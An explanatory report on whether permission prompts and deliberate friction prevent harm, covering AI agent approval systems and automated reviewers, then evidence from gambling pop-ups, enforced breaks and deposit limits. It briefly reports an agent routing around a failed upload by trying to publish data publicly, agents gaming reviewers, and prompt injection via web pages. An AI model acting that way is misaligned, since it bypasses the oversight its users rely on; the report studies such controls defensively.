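# Do confirmation prompts and deliberate friction stop harmful actions by AI agents?

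## What a confirmation prompt must do to prevent harm

A confirmation prompt is a question that a person must answer before a computer system takes an action. For example, a person may have to confirm that they want to permanently delete a file, or check a bank payment before it goes through. These prompts are a form of friction, which is anything designers deliberately add to make an action slower or more effortful.

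*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an agent as a system that combines a large language model with ordinary software to call and run external tools. Unlike a chatbot, which only writes text, an agent can also delete files, send email or spend money. Many agents therefore stop before a risky step and ask a person to approve it. This new use of the confirmation prompt is called a permission prompt.

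### How agents get permission to act

The simplest arrangement is for the user to approve each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way in its Manual mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it reads files freely but stops for approval before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

Standing rules always allow, always block, or always ask about a given type of action. They reduce the number of prompts, but a loosely written rule can allow far more than its writer intended. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) points out that a rule allowing any Python command is in practice close to a rule allowing everything.

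In the remaining arrangement, a model acts as an automated reviewer, checking each proposed action and allowing it, blocking it or passing it to a person. Anthropic calls its version auto mode, and new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans have started in this mode since August 2026. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar reviewer for the company's agent Codex, which works inside a sandbox (a restricted area of the computer) and needs approval to reach outside it. Products combine these arrangements. In Claude Code, a rule that forbids an action still applies in auto mode, and the tool goes back to prompting the person after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

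Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set permissions, and in May and June 2026 they also worked through five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Twelve of the 21 proposals try to spare the user the work of spelling out permissions, for example by accepting rules in plain language or predicting them from the task, and only three rely on asking the user to judge actions as they come up. By contrast, four of the five commercial agents relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. The usual alternative was an automated reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. Michael and Roesner did not measure how people answered the prompts, and they base their warning that overwhelmed users grant too much on earlier research into privacy settings. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, finds that existing work offers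 little insight into how developers interpret and answer these requests.

Even if people answer prompts badly, there is reason to ask them, because some decisions depend on things only the user knows. Michael and Roesner imagine a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. The rule would frustrate a traveler who uses a small booking service, and it would let the agent share the details of someone who wants no one to have them. Cranor argued in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008) that designers should take the person out of the decision wherever software is likely to decide better. Her example was antivirus software, which once asked about every virus it found and later quarantined them without asking.

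### Kinds of friction

The mildest kind of friction is a message, which gives information without requiring a response. Cranor places messages on a scale from passive to active. An icon that changes color is passive and easy to miss, while a message that covers the screen is active and interrupts the person. A question requires an answer, and a reconfirmation prompt asks again about something the person has already requested. A delay postpones the action whatever the person answers, and a compulsory wait before a request is carried out is called a cooling-off period. Some systems make the person retype a value, such as the name of the thing they are about to delete, so that they can't approve the action with a single reflexive click.

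The other two kinds do not depend on the person's judgment at the moment of action. With a limit set in advance, such as a monthly spending cap, the person makes the decision at a calmer time. A hard stop is a block that the person facing it cannot click past. Whether a block is a hard stop therefore depends on who faces it. A company's administrator can forbid an action in Claude Code for every employee, but someone working alone can rewrite their own rule.

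### The chain from prompt to prevented harm

For a permission prompt to prevent harm, five things must happen in order: the prompt appears, the person notices it and what it contains, the person understands what the action would do, the person refuses, and the harm does not then come about by some other route. This sequence adapts Cranor's framework, which builds on research into warning labels and follows a communication from delivery through comprehension and motivation to behavior.

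A confirmation prompt can't prevent harm if it never appears, however careful the user is. When Michael and Roesner set an email tool to "Needs approval" in the Claude chatbot, the chatbot still created a draft without asking. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, gave them no way to set permissions, and it opened Gmail without asking, although the ordinary chat mode needed permission to do so.

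A person may notice a prompt because it halts all work, yet not read the command inside it. Cranor separates switching attention to a message from keeping it there long enough to take the message in. Understanding the command also takes some expertise, since it may be a line of code whose effect depends on which folder it runs in. Users tend to be motivated to approve, because the prompt holds up work they have asked for. Cranor observes that people who mind delay more than risk will ignore a warning, and that earlier false alarms make people less inclined to take the next one seriously.

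The last link matters more for agents than for most software, because an agent that meets an obstacle often tries something else. Anthropic describes a case inside the company in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The automated reviewer stopped it. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that it watches for attempts by Codex to game its reviewer and ends a run after repeated denials.

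The chain can be written as a product:

harm prevented = M × H × a × n × u × r × b

Here M is the number of harmful actions that the agent attempts and H is the average harm that each would do. The other letters are the probabilities that a prompt appears (a), that the person notices it (n), understands it (u) and refuses (r), and that the refusal binds (b), each given that the previous step succeeded. Cranor offered her framework as a checklist and deliberately left the relations between its parts vague, so the formula is stricter than what she proposed. It also leaves out cases where a person refuses without understanding the prompt. The formula shows how quickly small losses at each step add up. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the prompt prevents 59% of the harm. If the probability of noticing falls to 0.3 and the others stay at 0.9, it prevents 20%.

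Prompts also cost something, and four measures help to set the cost against the benefit. Prevalence, written p, is the share of prompts that concern a harmful action. The catch rate, c, is the share of the harmful actions reaching a reviewer that the reviewer refuses, and the false refusal rate, f, is the same share for harmless actions. The approval rate is the share of all prompts that the reviewer approves, harmful or not. With T for the cost of the time spent on one prompt and L for the cost of wrongly refusing a harmless action, the average prompt is worth

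p × c × b × H − T − (1 − p) × f × L

Suppose that 2 in 1,000 prompts are for harmful actions, and that a careful reviewer spends ten seconds on each prompt and catches 90% of the harmful ones. Suppose also that every refusal stops the action, and that the reviewer wrongly refuses 1% of harmless actions, losing five minutes each time. The prompts then save more time than they take if a harmful action would destroy more than about two hours of work. For a reviewer who glances at each prompt for one second, catches 10% of harmful actions and never refuses a harmless one, the threshold is lower, at about an hour and a half. But 90% of the harmful actions still go through, so prompts can save time overall while preventing little of the harm.

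### Why the approval rate proves little

The approval rate is the least informative of these figures but the easiest to collect, because every answered prompt counts towards it and nobody has to decide afterwards which actions were harmful. The table shows four imaginary reviewers who each answer 1,000 prompts, 2 of which are harmful.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions refused (of 2) | Harmless actions refused (of 998) | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Approval rate |
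|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Never reads, always approves | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Careful but overcautious | 2 | 28 | 100% | 2.8% | 97% |
| Refuses the wrong things | 0 | 30 | 0% | 3.0% | 97% |

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and it interprets this as a sign that many users click by reflex. They may, but the figure fits attentive users with harmless agents equally well. The approval rate would differ by only a fifth of a percentage point between users who catch every harmful action and users who catch none, so a rate of 97% cannot distinguish the two.

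When harmful actions are common, the approval rate limits what share of them the reviewer can have caught, because the reviewer cannot have refused more harmful actions than they refused in total. If 10% of prompts were harmful and the reviewer approved 97% of all prompts, they caught at most 30% of the harmful ones. If only 2 in 1,000 prompts were harmful, the 3% they refused could include all of the harmful prompts or none.

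Measuring the catch rate requires harmful actions that the experimenter has planted or identified. OpenAI tests the safety of its automated reviewer on partly constructed test sets, because real traffic contains too few dangerous cases, and uses approval rates on its own staff's traffic to judge convenience. Because harmful actions are rare, most of a user's refusals can be mistakes even when the user is careful. The reviewer in the earlier example, who catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly refuses 1% of harmless ones, refuses about ten harmless actions and fewer than two harmful ones in 1,000 prompts. That gives the reviewer little encouragement to keep refusing.

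### Why attention fades

Psychologists have described three mechanisms that could lower a reviewer's catch rate. The simplest is habituation, the weakening of attention to a stimulus as it is repeated. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, describe it as learning to ignore what is irrelevant, and they exclude declines that come from tired senses or muscles. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* lists two properties of habituation that bear on prompts. The response fades faster when the stimulus comes more often, and it recovers at least in part after a pause. Cranor cautioned designers that frequent interruptions over minor hazards may teach people to ignore similar-looking warnings about serious ones. A needless prompt therefore lowers the catch rate of the prompts that follow, an effect the expression above leaves out.

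People are more likely to miss a target when it is rare. In visual search experiments, people look for a target among similar objects and report whether it is there. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of trials containing a target fell from half to 1%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs extended the pattern to rarer targets, using millions of trials from a game in which players had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. These frequencies are for each kind of item, not illegal items as a whole, so a reviewer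 who occasionally sees harmful actions could still be poor at spotting one very rare kind.

Researchers disagree about why this happens. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarizes one finding, that people become less willing to report a target, so correct detections and false alarms both fall. In the terms used here, the catch rate and the false refusal rate would both drop. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), traced many misses to hasty answers that people corrected when they had the chance. An approved command usually runs at once, so the user has no chance to correct a hasty approval. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people each search 1,420 displays, with targets in either 10% or 50% of them, and asked after a quarter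 of the searches whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of low prevalence.

Making people wait before they can answer does not remove the low-prevalence effect, according to the review of earlier attempts in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). The paper instead tested scattering extra displays with known targets through the task and showing people afterwards where each target had been. In an experiment with 102 students, this raised detection of the real targets without a measurable rise in false alarms, but later experiments found that the benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, by contrast, reports no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, and suggests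 that its task may have been too easy. Reading a proposed command differs from scanning a screen for the letter T, so the percentages should not be applied to agents, though the direction of the effect plausibly can be.

People who oversee a system that is nearly always right tend to become complacent and check it less. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that this happens when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They treat automation bias as a closely related error, in which people using an imperfect decision aid overlook problems the aid misses or follow its wrong advice. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. A programmer who lets an agent work in one window while writing in another meets the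 conditions for complacency almost exactly.

A long session with a good agent combines all three conditions: many similar prompts, hardly any of them harmful, from a system that has earned some trust. Anthropic found that testers using Claude Code caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but the decline alone could not show which mechanism was responsible. The difference matters for design because fewer prompts should slow habituation, but complacency may remain if the agent still seldom proposes anything harmful.

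### Whose action the prompt questions

Much of the evidence on friction comes from people confirming their own actions. Cranor borrows the psychologist James Reason's distinction between slips, in which someone carries out a sound plan wrongly, and mistakes, in which the plan itself cannot achieve its goal. A clinician who means to order a drug for one patient but has another patient's record open has made a slip. The clinician already knows the right answer, so a prompt only has to remind them of it. Someone about to enter a password on a fraudulent website is making a mistake because they lack information, which the prompt has to supply. A gambler raising a bet fits neither category, because they know what the button does and press it correctly. The problem is an impulse they may see differently an hour later.

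The person answering a permission prompt judges an action they did not plan. The agent may have misread the request, obeyed instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, or gone beyond its task. The person has to work out what the action would do and then whether it serves the task, often without having followed the steps that led to it.

Remedies that work in one setting can therefore fail in another. A cooling-off period helps a gambler if the urge passes, but a command that would wipe a database is just as destructive ten minutes later, so waiting helps only if the reviewer uses the time to investigate. Retyping a patient's details makes a clinician compare the order with what they already intended, whereas a reviewer who retypes an agent's command may only be copying it. Evidence on habituation should apply better to agents, because it concerns the repetition of the prompt rather than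 who chose the action. Hard stops apply best because they don't depend on the reviewer's attention, but somebody has to be able to specify the forbidden action beforehand, and the imagined passport rule shows how quickly that becomes difficult.

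## Gambling: pop-up messages and enforced breaks

Online gambling operators log every bet, so researchers can see what people did after an interruption without relying on their memory. Operators use two main kinds of interruption. A reality check is a message that stops play and shows the gambler how long they have played or how much money they have spent. An enforced break locks the gambler out for a fixed time.

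The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Do behaviorally informed pop-up messages curb problematic gambling behavior* (2023) quotes an industry code's requirements for reality checks. A reality check must show the player's wins and losses and the length of the session, and stay on screen long enough for the player to take in. The player must accept it before play resumes and be able to quit at that point, which makes it a reconfirmation prompt.

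Both tools target what psychologists call dissociation, a trance-like absorption in which players lose track of time and money. Pop-up messages show players how much of each they have spent and give them a moment to decide whether to continue. Enforced breaks stop them from playing for a while, in the hope that the urge will fade.

### Slot-machine pop-ups on a real gambling site

In 2011 the Austrian site win2day added a pop-up for anyone who played 1,000 slot games in a row, which takes about an hour. It read "You have now played 1,000 slot games. Do you want to continue?" and stayed on screen until the player pressed yes or no. *Is "pop-up" messaging in online slot machine gambling effective* (Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths, 2014) compared random samples of 400,000 sessions each from before and after the change. About 1% of sessions in each sample reached 1,000 games. Of these, 5 of 4,220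 ended at exactly the thousandth game before the pop-up was added, compared with 45 of 4,205 afterwards.

Stopping became nine times as common, rising from 0.12% to 1.07% of long sessions. That is about one extra stop for every 105 times the message appeared, and roughly 99% of players chose to go on.

The effect is hard to doubt, even though nobody randomized the players. Between 990 and 1,010 games, the number of sessions ending spiked only at the thousandth game, and only after the site introduced the message. But the researchers counted only where sessions ended, not whether the 45 players lost less money or came back an hour later. They also didn't know which players had a gambling problem, so nobody can work out a catch rate. Some of the people who pressed yes may have been playing within their means.

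Better wording helped a little. In September 2013 the site replaced the plain question with a longer message, which added that few people play more than 1,000 games, that the chance of winning does not rise as a session goes on, and that taking a break often helps. Auer and Griffiths (2015), in *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up*, compared 800,000 sessions from the three months before the change with 800,000 from the three months after. The share of long sessions in which players stopped at the message roughly doubled, from 0.67% (75 of 11,232) to 1.4% (169 of 11,878), a gain of about three quarters of a percentage point.

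The comparison may overstate the new text's advantage, because players had been seeing the old message for about two years and the new one for at most three months. The old message had stopped 1.07% of long sessions in the first study but only 0.67% by mid-2013. Habituation could explain this decline, but so could a different mix of players. Auer and Griffiths acknowledge that they cannot tell which of the added sentences worked, or whether the new message did better just because it was longer.

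Most players who stopped at a message in one session played on past it in another. This was true of 59 of the 71 players who stopped at the plain message and 98 of the 139 who stopped at the longer one.

Both papers declare no competing interests, but their authors had ties to the industry. Malischnig worked for the operator that supplied the data and conceived the first study. Auer was a director of the firm neccton, and the 2014 paper describes him as an expert in developing responsible-gambling software.

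### Why the pooled results look stronger

*The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 papers on pop-ups and reached a more favorable conclusion. It reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. The effect was 0.41 for thoughts, such as mistaken beliefs about the odds or estimates of time and money spent, and 0.51 for behavior, conventionally considered a medium effect. The behavior figure combines money spent with betting speed, number of games and the decision to stop, so it is not an estimate of the effect on spending.

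The clearest spending figure they quote from outside the laboratory comes from a randomized study of 831 university students. On average, students who saw a strongly worded warning bet $17.70 over 15.8 spins, while those who saw no warning bet $24.90 over 18.1 spins.

Seventeen of the behavioral estimates came from laboratories and four from natural settings, and Bjørseth and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. That sounds reassuring, but it owes something to the way g treats rare events. To turn their own result into a standardized effect, Auer and Griffiths took the natural logarithm of a ratio and divided it by 1.81:

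d = ln(odds ratio) / 1.81

Here d is closely related to g, and the odds ratio compares the odds of stopping with and without the message. The 2014 figures give an odds ratio of about 9.1 and therefore a d of about 1.2. Bjørseth and colleagues also list the 2014 study among the five with effects above 1. An effect of that size counts as large, yet 99% of players clicked past the message. The formula uses only the odds ratio, so a rise from 0.1% to 1% in the share of players who stop gives about the same d as a rise from 10% to 50%.

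Only the two Austrian studies observed gamblers betting their own money in their usual surroundings. Two of the 18 papers followed participants afterwards, one for a week and the other for two weeks. Too few of the 18 included problem gamblers to show whether pop-ups help them. Bjørseth and colleagues disclose that Griffiths, a co-author, consults for gambling companies and that his university receives research funding from Norsk Tipping, Norway's state gambling operator.

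Two later trials try to bring real stakes into a controlled setting. Caillon, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Warning Pop-Up Messages on the Gambling Behavior, Craving, and Cognitions*, had people gamble their own money on their favorite site in a laboratory. Among at-risk gamblers who saw informative messages, the illusion of controlling the outcome was weaker 15 days later. The protocol for *Effects of Prevention Messages for Electronic Gambling Machines on Behaviors and Cognitions*, from November 2025, describes a trial in which 80 people in a replica bar will believe they are risking their own money. The trial will also follow individual players, whereas Auer and Griffiths analyzed sessions, several of which could belong to the same person.

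### Which messages work, and whether players must answer them

Messages that interrupt play are easier to remember than fixed signs. Bjørseth and colleagues cite experiments in which people recalled them better, both immediately and two weeks later. But players don't always read them. *Breaks in Play* (Blaszczynski, Cowley and colleagues, 2015) describes a Canadian study in which pop-ups froze gaming machines for 15 seconds, and about half of the players reportedly carried on without reading them.

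The content of a message also seems to matter. In *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling*, Harris and Griffiths found little evidence that factual information alone changes what gamblers do. Bjørseth and colleagues found that their five largest effects all came from messages about the player's own gambling, such as a notice that the player had reached a limit they had set. Messages with no effect tended to be general statements about how the game works. However, Bjørseth and colleagues noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, and the studies were small and very different from one another. A large randomized experiment in Norway, described below, found no benefit from showing players figures about their own gambling.

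Researchers have rarely isolated the effect of making people respond. The best recent evidence comes from *Educational interventions for erroneous gambling beliefs among Norwegian online casino players* (2026), for which Norsk Tipping randomly assigned 18,981 new casino customers to an educational video, a quiz or neither. The material was voluntary for some and compulsory for others. When the video was voluntary, 42% of customers started it and 7% finished, while 24% finished the voluntary quiz. When customers had to start the video before they could play, 2,693 of 2,697 did so. Compulsion clearly gets the material onto the screen, but customers may not be watching it.

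A compulsory step also has to be hard to avoid. In *Mandatory verses voluntary self-tests for new online casino customers* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 1,825 customers of the Swedish operator Svenska Spel to receive no message, up to four invitations to take a self-test of their gambling, or a compulsory self-test at login. Customers could skip the compulsory test by opening it and pressing the browser's back button.

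Other messages need no response. In August 2025 the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organization, randomly assigned 4,532 UK adults to see a simulated gambling site with either no message or one of three safer-gambling messages at the top. BIT (2025) aimed to measure whether participants intended to take protective steps, such as setting up a safer-gambling tool, and gave them only hypothetical money to bet. Researchers can use this design to compare wordings, but not to learn what someone would do halfway through a losing session.

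### How a break can backfire

Blaszczynski and colleagues tested breaks with no warning message. They had 141 university students play computer blackjack for 15 minutes and then either carry on after a short questionnaire or stop for three or eight minutes to read about Leonardo da Vinci. Craving to continue was lowest among students who had no break. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 30.1 after the three-minute break and 38.8 after the eight-minute one. The breaks did not reduce dissociation.

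The students' irritation explained most of the increase in the statistical model, accounting for 5.65 of the 9.20 points by which craving rose with each step up in break length. Blaszczynski and colleagues draw on a theory that interrupting a habitual act creates an unpleasant tension, which drives the person to finish it. They point to the phone game *Candy Crush*, which makes players wait after they run out of lives but lets them pay to skip the wait. A news article they cite attributes part of the game's profits to those pauses.

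The students played for a chance at a $40 prize, and some found the game dull, so 15 minutes of it is not much like an hour at a slot machine. By the end of the second round, the groups did not differ in how much they wanted to continue. A pause can also calm people, and *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (2024) includes a study in which a three-minute break slowed people's betting while they were losing.

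### Enforced breaks with real gamblers

Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths (2019), in *The effects of a mandatory play break on subsequent gambling*, looked for either effect in the records of 7,190 people using Norsk Tipping's gaming terminals, which paused play for 90 seconds after an hour. They matched the interrupted sessions with similar ones without a break. The break made no significant difference to the length of the next session or the amount staked in it. Spending over the following 24 hours was higher after a break, which the researchers attributed to heavier gamblers being more likely to trigger one.

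Norsk Tipping then ran an experiment on its website in April and May 2020. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2021) covers 21,129 players and 156,989 breaks. The operator randomly assigned players to breaks of 90 seconds, five minutes or 15 minutes after an hour of continuous play, and kept 60% of them on the existing 90-second version. The table gives the results for the groups that received no personal feedback, with times measured from the moment the player could gamble again.

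| Length of break | Half of breaks: player back within | A quarter of breaks: player away for at least | Median change in amount bet, hour after against hour before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds (existing version) | 0.5 minutes | 2.2 minutes | −20% |
| 90 seconds, with logout button | 0.6 minutes | 3.0 minutes | −19% |
| 5 minutes, with logout button | 1.6 minutes | 9.1 minutes | −19% |
| 15 minutes, with logout button | 6.5 minutes | 39.9 minutes | −17% |

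In the paper's regression, a 15-minute break lengthened the voluntary pause that followed by 809% compared with a 90-second break. According to the table, though, the typical player stayed away only about six minutes longer. Some of that extra time may have come from players who wandered off and missed the end of the countdown. In a quarter of cases the player stayed away for 40 minutes or more, which is better evidence that a long break can end a session.

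Betting fell by about a fifth in every group, including the one whose break had not changed. Hopfgartner and colleagues suggest that an hour of uninterrupted play is unusually heavy gambling, so the next hour tends to be lighter whatever happens in between. Longer breaks did not raise stakes, which is evidence against the concern that craving builds up during a pause and leads to heavier betting. But every group had some kind of break, so the experiment cannot show whether a 90-second break is better than no break. The researchers also did not report whether players lost less over the whole day.

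Smaller design choices had modest effects. Adding a logout button to the message lengthened the voluntary pause by 24%, and hiding the countdown lengthened it by 66%, to a median of one minute. Telling players how much they had bet, won and lost that day did not change how long they stayed away. Blaszczynski and colleagues had proposed pairing breaks with messages that prompt people to reconsider. This result gives little support to that idea, at least when the messages only show figures.

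In a second analysis, Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2023), in *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, separated "hurried" players, who usually resumed within seconds, from the rest. The 15-minute break lengthened the hurried players' pauses by 1,863% and the other players' by 966%, and the paper concludes that hurried gamblers responded more strongly. But the hurried players' median pause was only about ten seconds to begin with, so it grew by roughly three minutes, compared with about 13 minutes for the others.

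Players who used the logout button stayed away longest, and more players used it when the break was longer. Those who logged out had presumably decided to stop, so the button may only have made that decision easy to carry out. Most of the effect disappeared once the operator restored the 90-second break for everyone. It lasted only among people who had sat through more than nine of the 15-minute breaks, whose pauses remained about 60% longer than before. About 97% of players in every group kept gambling with Norsk Tipping after the experiment.

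The strongest result comes from a much longer break with a different trigger. In August 2021 the online operator Skillonnet began blocking British customers for an hour after their tenth deposit in a day. Repeated deposits are easier to defend as a sign of trouble than time played. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) compared the 27 days before the change with the 27 days after it, covering 2,021 players. The share who made an eleventh deposit that day fell from 73% to 32%, and the share who kept betting after the tenth deposit fell from nearly 100% to 55%.

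The study compared players before and after the change, without random assignment, and measured the drop only up to midnight. Part of that drop is automatic, because the block prevented anyone who made a tenth deposit after 11 p.m. from making another that day. The next day, 59% of the blocked players deposited again, about the same as the 58% before the change, and slightly more of them placed a bet (71%, compared with 66%). Three weeks later, players who were blocked in the first week were depositing, betting and playing about as much as comparable players had before the block was introduced.

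## Gambling: deposit limits and the wait before raising them

A deposit limit caps how much money a customer can pay into a gambling account over a set period. Customers can choose a limit before they place a bet, and the operator then enforces it, whereas pop-up messages and enforced breaks interrupt people who are already gambling. Like a standing rule for an AI agent, a deposit limit determines in advance how a class of later requests will be handled.

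### How a limit works

The Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards* sets out Britain's current rules. The customer types an amount into an empty box and picks a period of 24 hours, seven days or a month. Once deposits reach that amount, the operator must refuse any more until the period restarts. If a customer sets two limits, the stricter one applies, so £10 a day combined with £100 a week allows only £70 a week.

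When a customer lowers their deposit limit, the change takes effect immediately, but an increase requires a cooling-off period of at least 24 hours. The customer must then confirm that they still want the increase. If they do nothing, the old limit stays.

The reasoning, as BIT puts it, is that people make better decisions about money in a "cold" emotional state than in a "hot" one. Customers can lower their limit immediately but must wait to raise it, so the urge to spend more has time to pass. Without the wait, anyone who reached their limit could raise it and keep gambling, and the limit would do little more than a pop-up does.

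A deposit limit covers only new deposits, so customers can still bet whatever is in their account, including winnings. Some operators also offer a loss limit, which counts stakes minus winnings, or a net deposit limit, which subtracts withdrawals from deposits. The ordinary deposit limit ignores withdrawals and is called a gross deposit limit.

### An illustration: raising a limit mid-session

Suppose a customer has a weekly deposit limit of £50 that resets on Monday. At 10 p.m. on Friday she has deposited and lost the full £50, and she asks to raise the limit to £200.

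If the site raises her limit immediately, she can deposit another £150 within a minute. Asking her to reconfirm adds only one click, and she will probably say yes because she is still in the session and still wants to win her money back. About 99% of the Austrian slot players said yes when a pop-up asked whether they wanted to continue.

With a 24-hour wait, she can't deposit anything on Friday night. At 10 p.m. on Saturday she can confirm the increase, and if she has lost interest she only has to ignore the request. If she confirms, she can deposit the £150, and the wait has only postponed the spending. She could also have opened an account with another operator on Friday night.

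### Prompting people to set a limit

Few customers set limits unprompted. *Setting limits on expectations* (Heirene and Wohl, 2025) reports that operators' records typically show 1% to 17% of players using such voluntary tools.

Asking new customers to set a limit raises that share considerably. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) followed 4,328 people in Finland who opened accounts with the operator Paf and mainly played online slots. Paf randomly assigned them to no prompt or to a single prompt at one of three moments, which they could decline. Customers could lower a limit immediately, but raising or removing one took seven days. The table gives the results over 90 days. Paf kept its revenue figures confidential, so the researchers rescaled losses to make the median for the whole sample 100.

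| | No prompt | At registration | Before first deposit | After first deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,065 | 1,098 | 1,110 | 1,055 |
| Set a limit | 6.5% | 45.0% | 38.8% | 21.9% |
| Limit-setters who reached their limit | 74% | 47% | 53% | 61% |
| Limit-setters who raised or removed it | 40.6% | 31.4% | 29.2% | 39.0% |
| Customers who lost money overall | 79.2% | 79.1% | 80.5% | 77.5% |
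| Median net loss (rescaled) | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

The prompt at registration made customers about seven times as likely to set a limit, but losses barely differed between the groups. Among customers who lost money, those who saw a prompt lost an estimated 8% less than those who didn't, with a 95% confidence interval from about 20% less to 7% more (assuming the paper used natural logarithms). A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible. The results are much less certain for the most frequent gamblers, because each group had only about 100 of them.

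The trial tested the effect of prompting customers to set a limit, not the effect of the limit itself. Only 35% of the prompted customers set one, which dilutes any effect the limits had. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that measuring the effect of limits would require randomly assigning people to a compulsory limit of a certain size. They suspect that the customers who most needed a limit declined to set one, set it too high, or later raised or removed it. Customers who reached their limit saw a message that their deposit had been refused, with a link to change the limit.

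Nearly a third of the prompted gamblers who set a limit later raised or removed it, despite the seven-day wait. Every group faced the same wait, so the trial can't show how many more, if any, would have done so without it. Paf funded Ivanova's doctoral position.

Messages to existing customers had much less effect. *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers* (Heirene and Gainsbury, 2021) covered 26,560 regular customers of four Australian betting sites, most of whom received up to two messages about deposit limits. Within five days of a message, 161 of the 22,743 recipients had set a limit (0.71%), compared with 3 of the 3,817 customers in the control group (0.08%). That is one extra limit for roughly every 160 people contacted. Results did not clearly differ between messages that described the tool, praised its benefits or mentioned that other people found it helpful.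 Five months earlier, Australia had started requiring sites to make customers set a limit or opt out, so these customers had already turned one down.

The customers who did set limits then cut their betting. Among customers whose bets had averaged about $46, those who set limits reduced their average bet by $29 more than similar customers who didn't. But customers chose whether to set a limit, and those who did may already have decided to gamble less. The difference was clear only among people who spent low to moderate amounts, partly because the comparison group included few heavy gamblers. Heirene and Gainsbury could not tell whether people had moved their betting to other sites. Responsible Wagering Australia, an industry body, partly funded the study.

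Heirene and Wohl nevertheless call the evidence for limit-setting robust. They cite this study and another, of more than 49,500 online gamblers, which found the largest effects among the most intense players, according to Medical Xpress' *Voluntary limit-setting can keep intense online gamblers in check* (2020). Those players had also set their limits voluntarily, and comparing gamblers who choose to set a limit with those who don't can mislead. In the Finnish trial, among customers who saw no prompt, those who set a limit lost more than those who did not, presumably because heavier gamblers felt more need of one.

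### Suggested amounts and limits too high to matter

British sites used to offer deposit limits in a drop-down menu that typically ran from £5 to many thousands of pounds. BIT suspected that seeing the large figures led people to choose higher limits, an effect known as anchoring. In spring 2020 it invited 45,000 bet365 customers who had no deposit limit to set one, and randomly assigned them to see the usual menu, a menu with lower amounts or an empty box. Compared with the usual menu, the limits people chose were 45% lower with the lower-amount menu and 46% lower with the empty box.

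Only 1,731 people (4%) set a limit. Over the next 30 days, those who had seen the usual menu deposited an average of £446, compared with £426 for the lower menu and £361 for the empty box. The differences were not statistically significant. The £85 gap between the usual menu and the empty box could be chance, or a real effect that the trial was too small to confirm.

A default amount can also lead people to set lower limits. In an online experiment with 2,114 UK adults, BIT required some participants to set a limit and gave them a default of £50, which they could change. They chose £62 on average, or £57 if changing the default took an extra step. People who had to fill in an empty box chose £80. None of the participants were going to gamble with the money, so the experiment shows how a default affects the limit people choose but not how much they then spend.

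Making it harder to set a limit seems to be counterproductive. BIT (2021) tested "commitment devices", which are meant to discourage people from breaking their intentions. *GambleAware study finds safer gambling tools backfire* (Focus Gaming News) describes one of them, a pop-up that asked customers to share advice for another gambler who was setting a limit. The devices made no significant difference to deposits, and fewer people appeared to set a limit. In earlier trials, BIT found that removing steps increased uptake but did not change how people gambled.

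Many deposit limits are too high to affect anyone's gambling. BIT reports that about one in five British gambling accounts has a deposit limit, and that more than a third of those limits exceed £50,000. Caps set by operators can also be too high to affect most customers. *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (Broda, LaPlante and colleagues, 2008) examined two years of records from 47,000 customers of the betting site bwin, which capped deposits. Only 160 of them ever exceeded the cap.

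### Compulsory limits

A compulsory limit covers customers who wouldn't set one themselves, and it can stop others from choosing one so high that they never reach it. In Norway, Norsk Tipping caps net losses at 20,000 kroner (about €1,700) a month across all its games. Players must register for everything except paper scratch cards, according to *Concentration of gambling spending by product type*, so they can't get around the cap by switching between the operator's games. Norsk Tipping has also set lower caps for young adults, and Gaming Intelligence reports a cap of 5,000 kroner for those aged 22 to 24.

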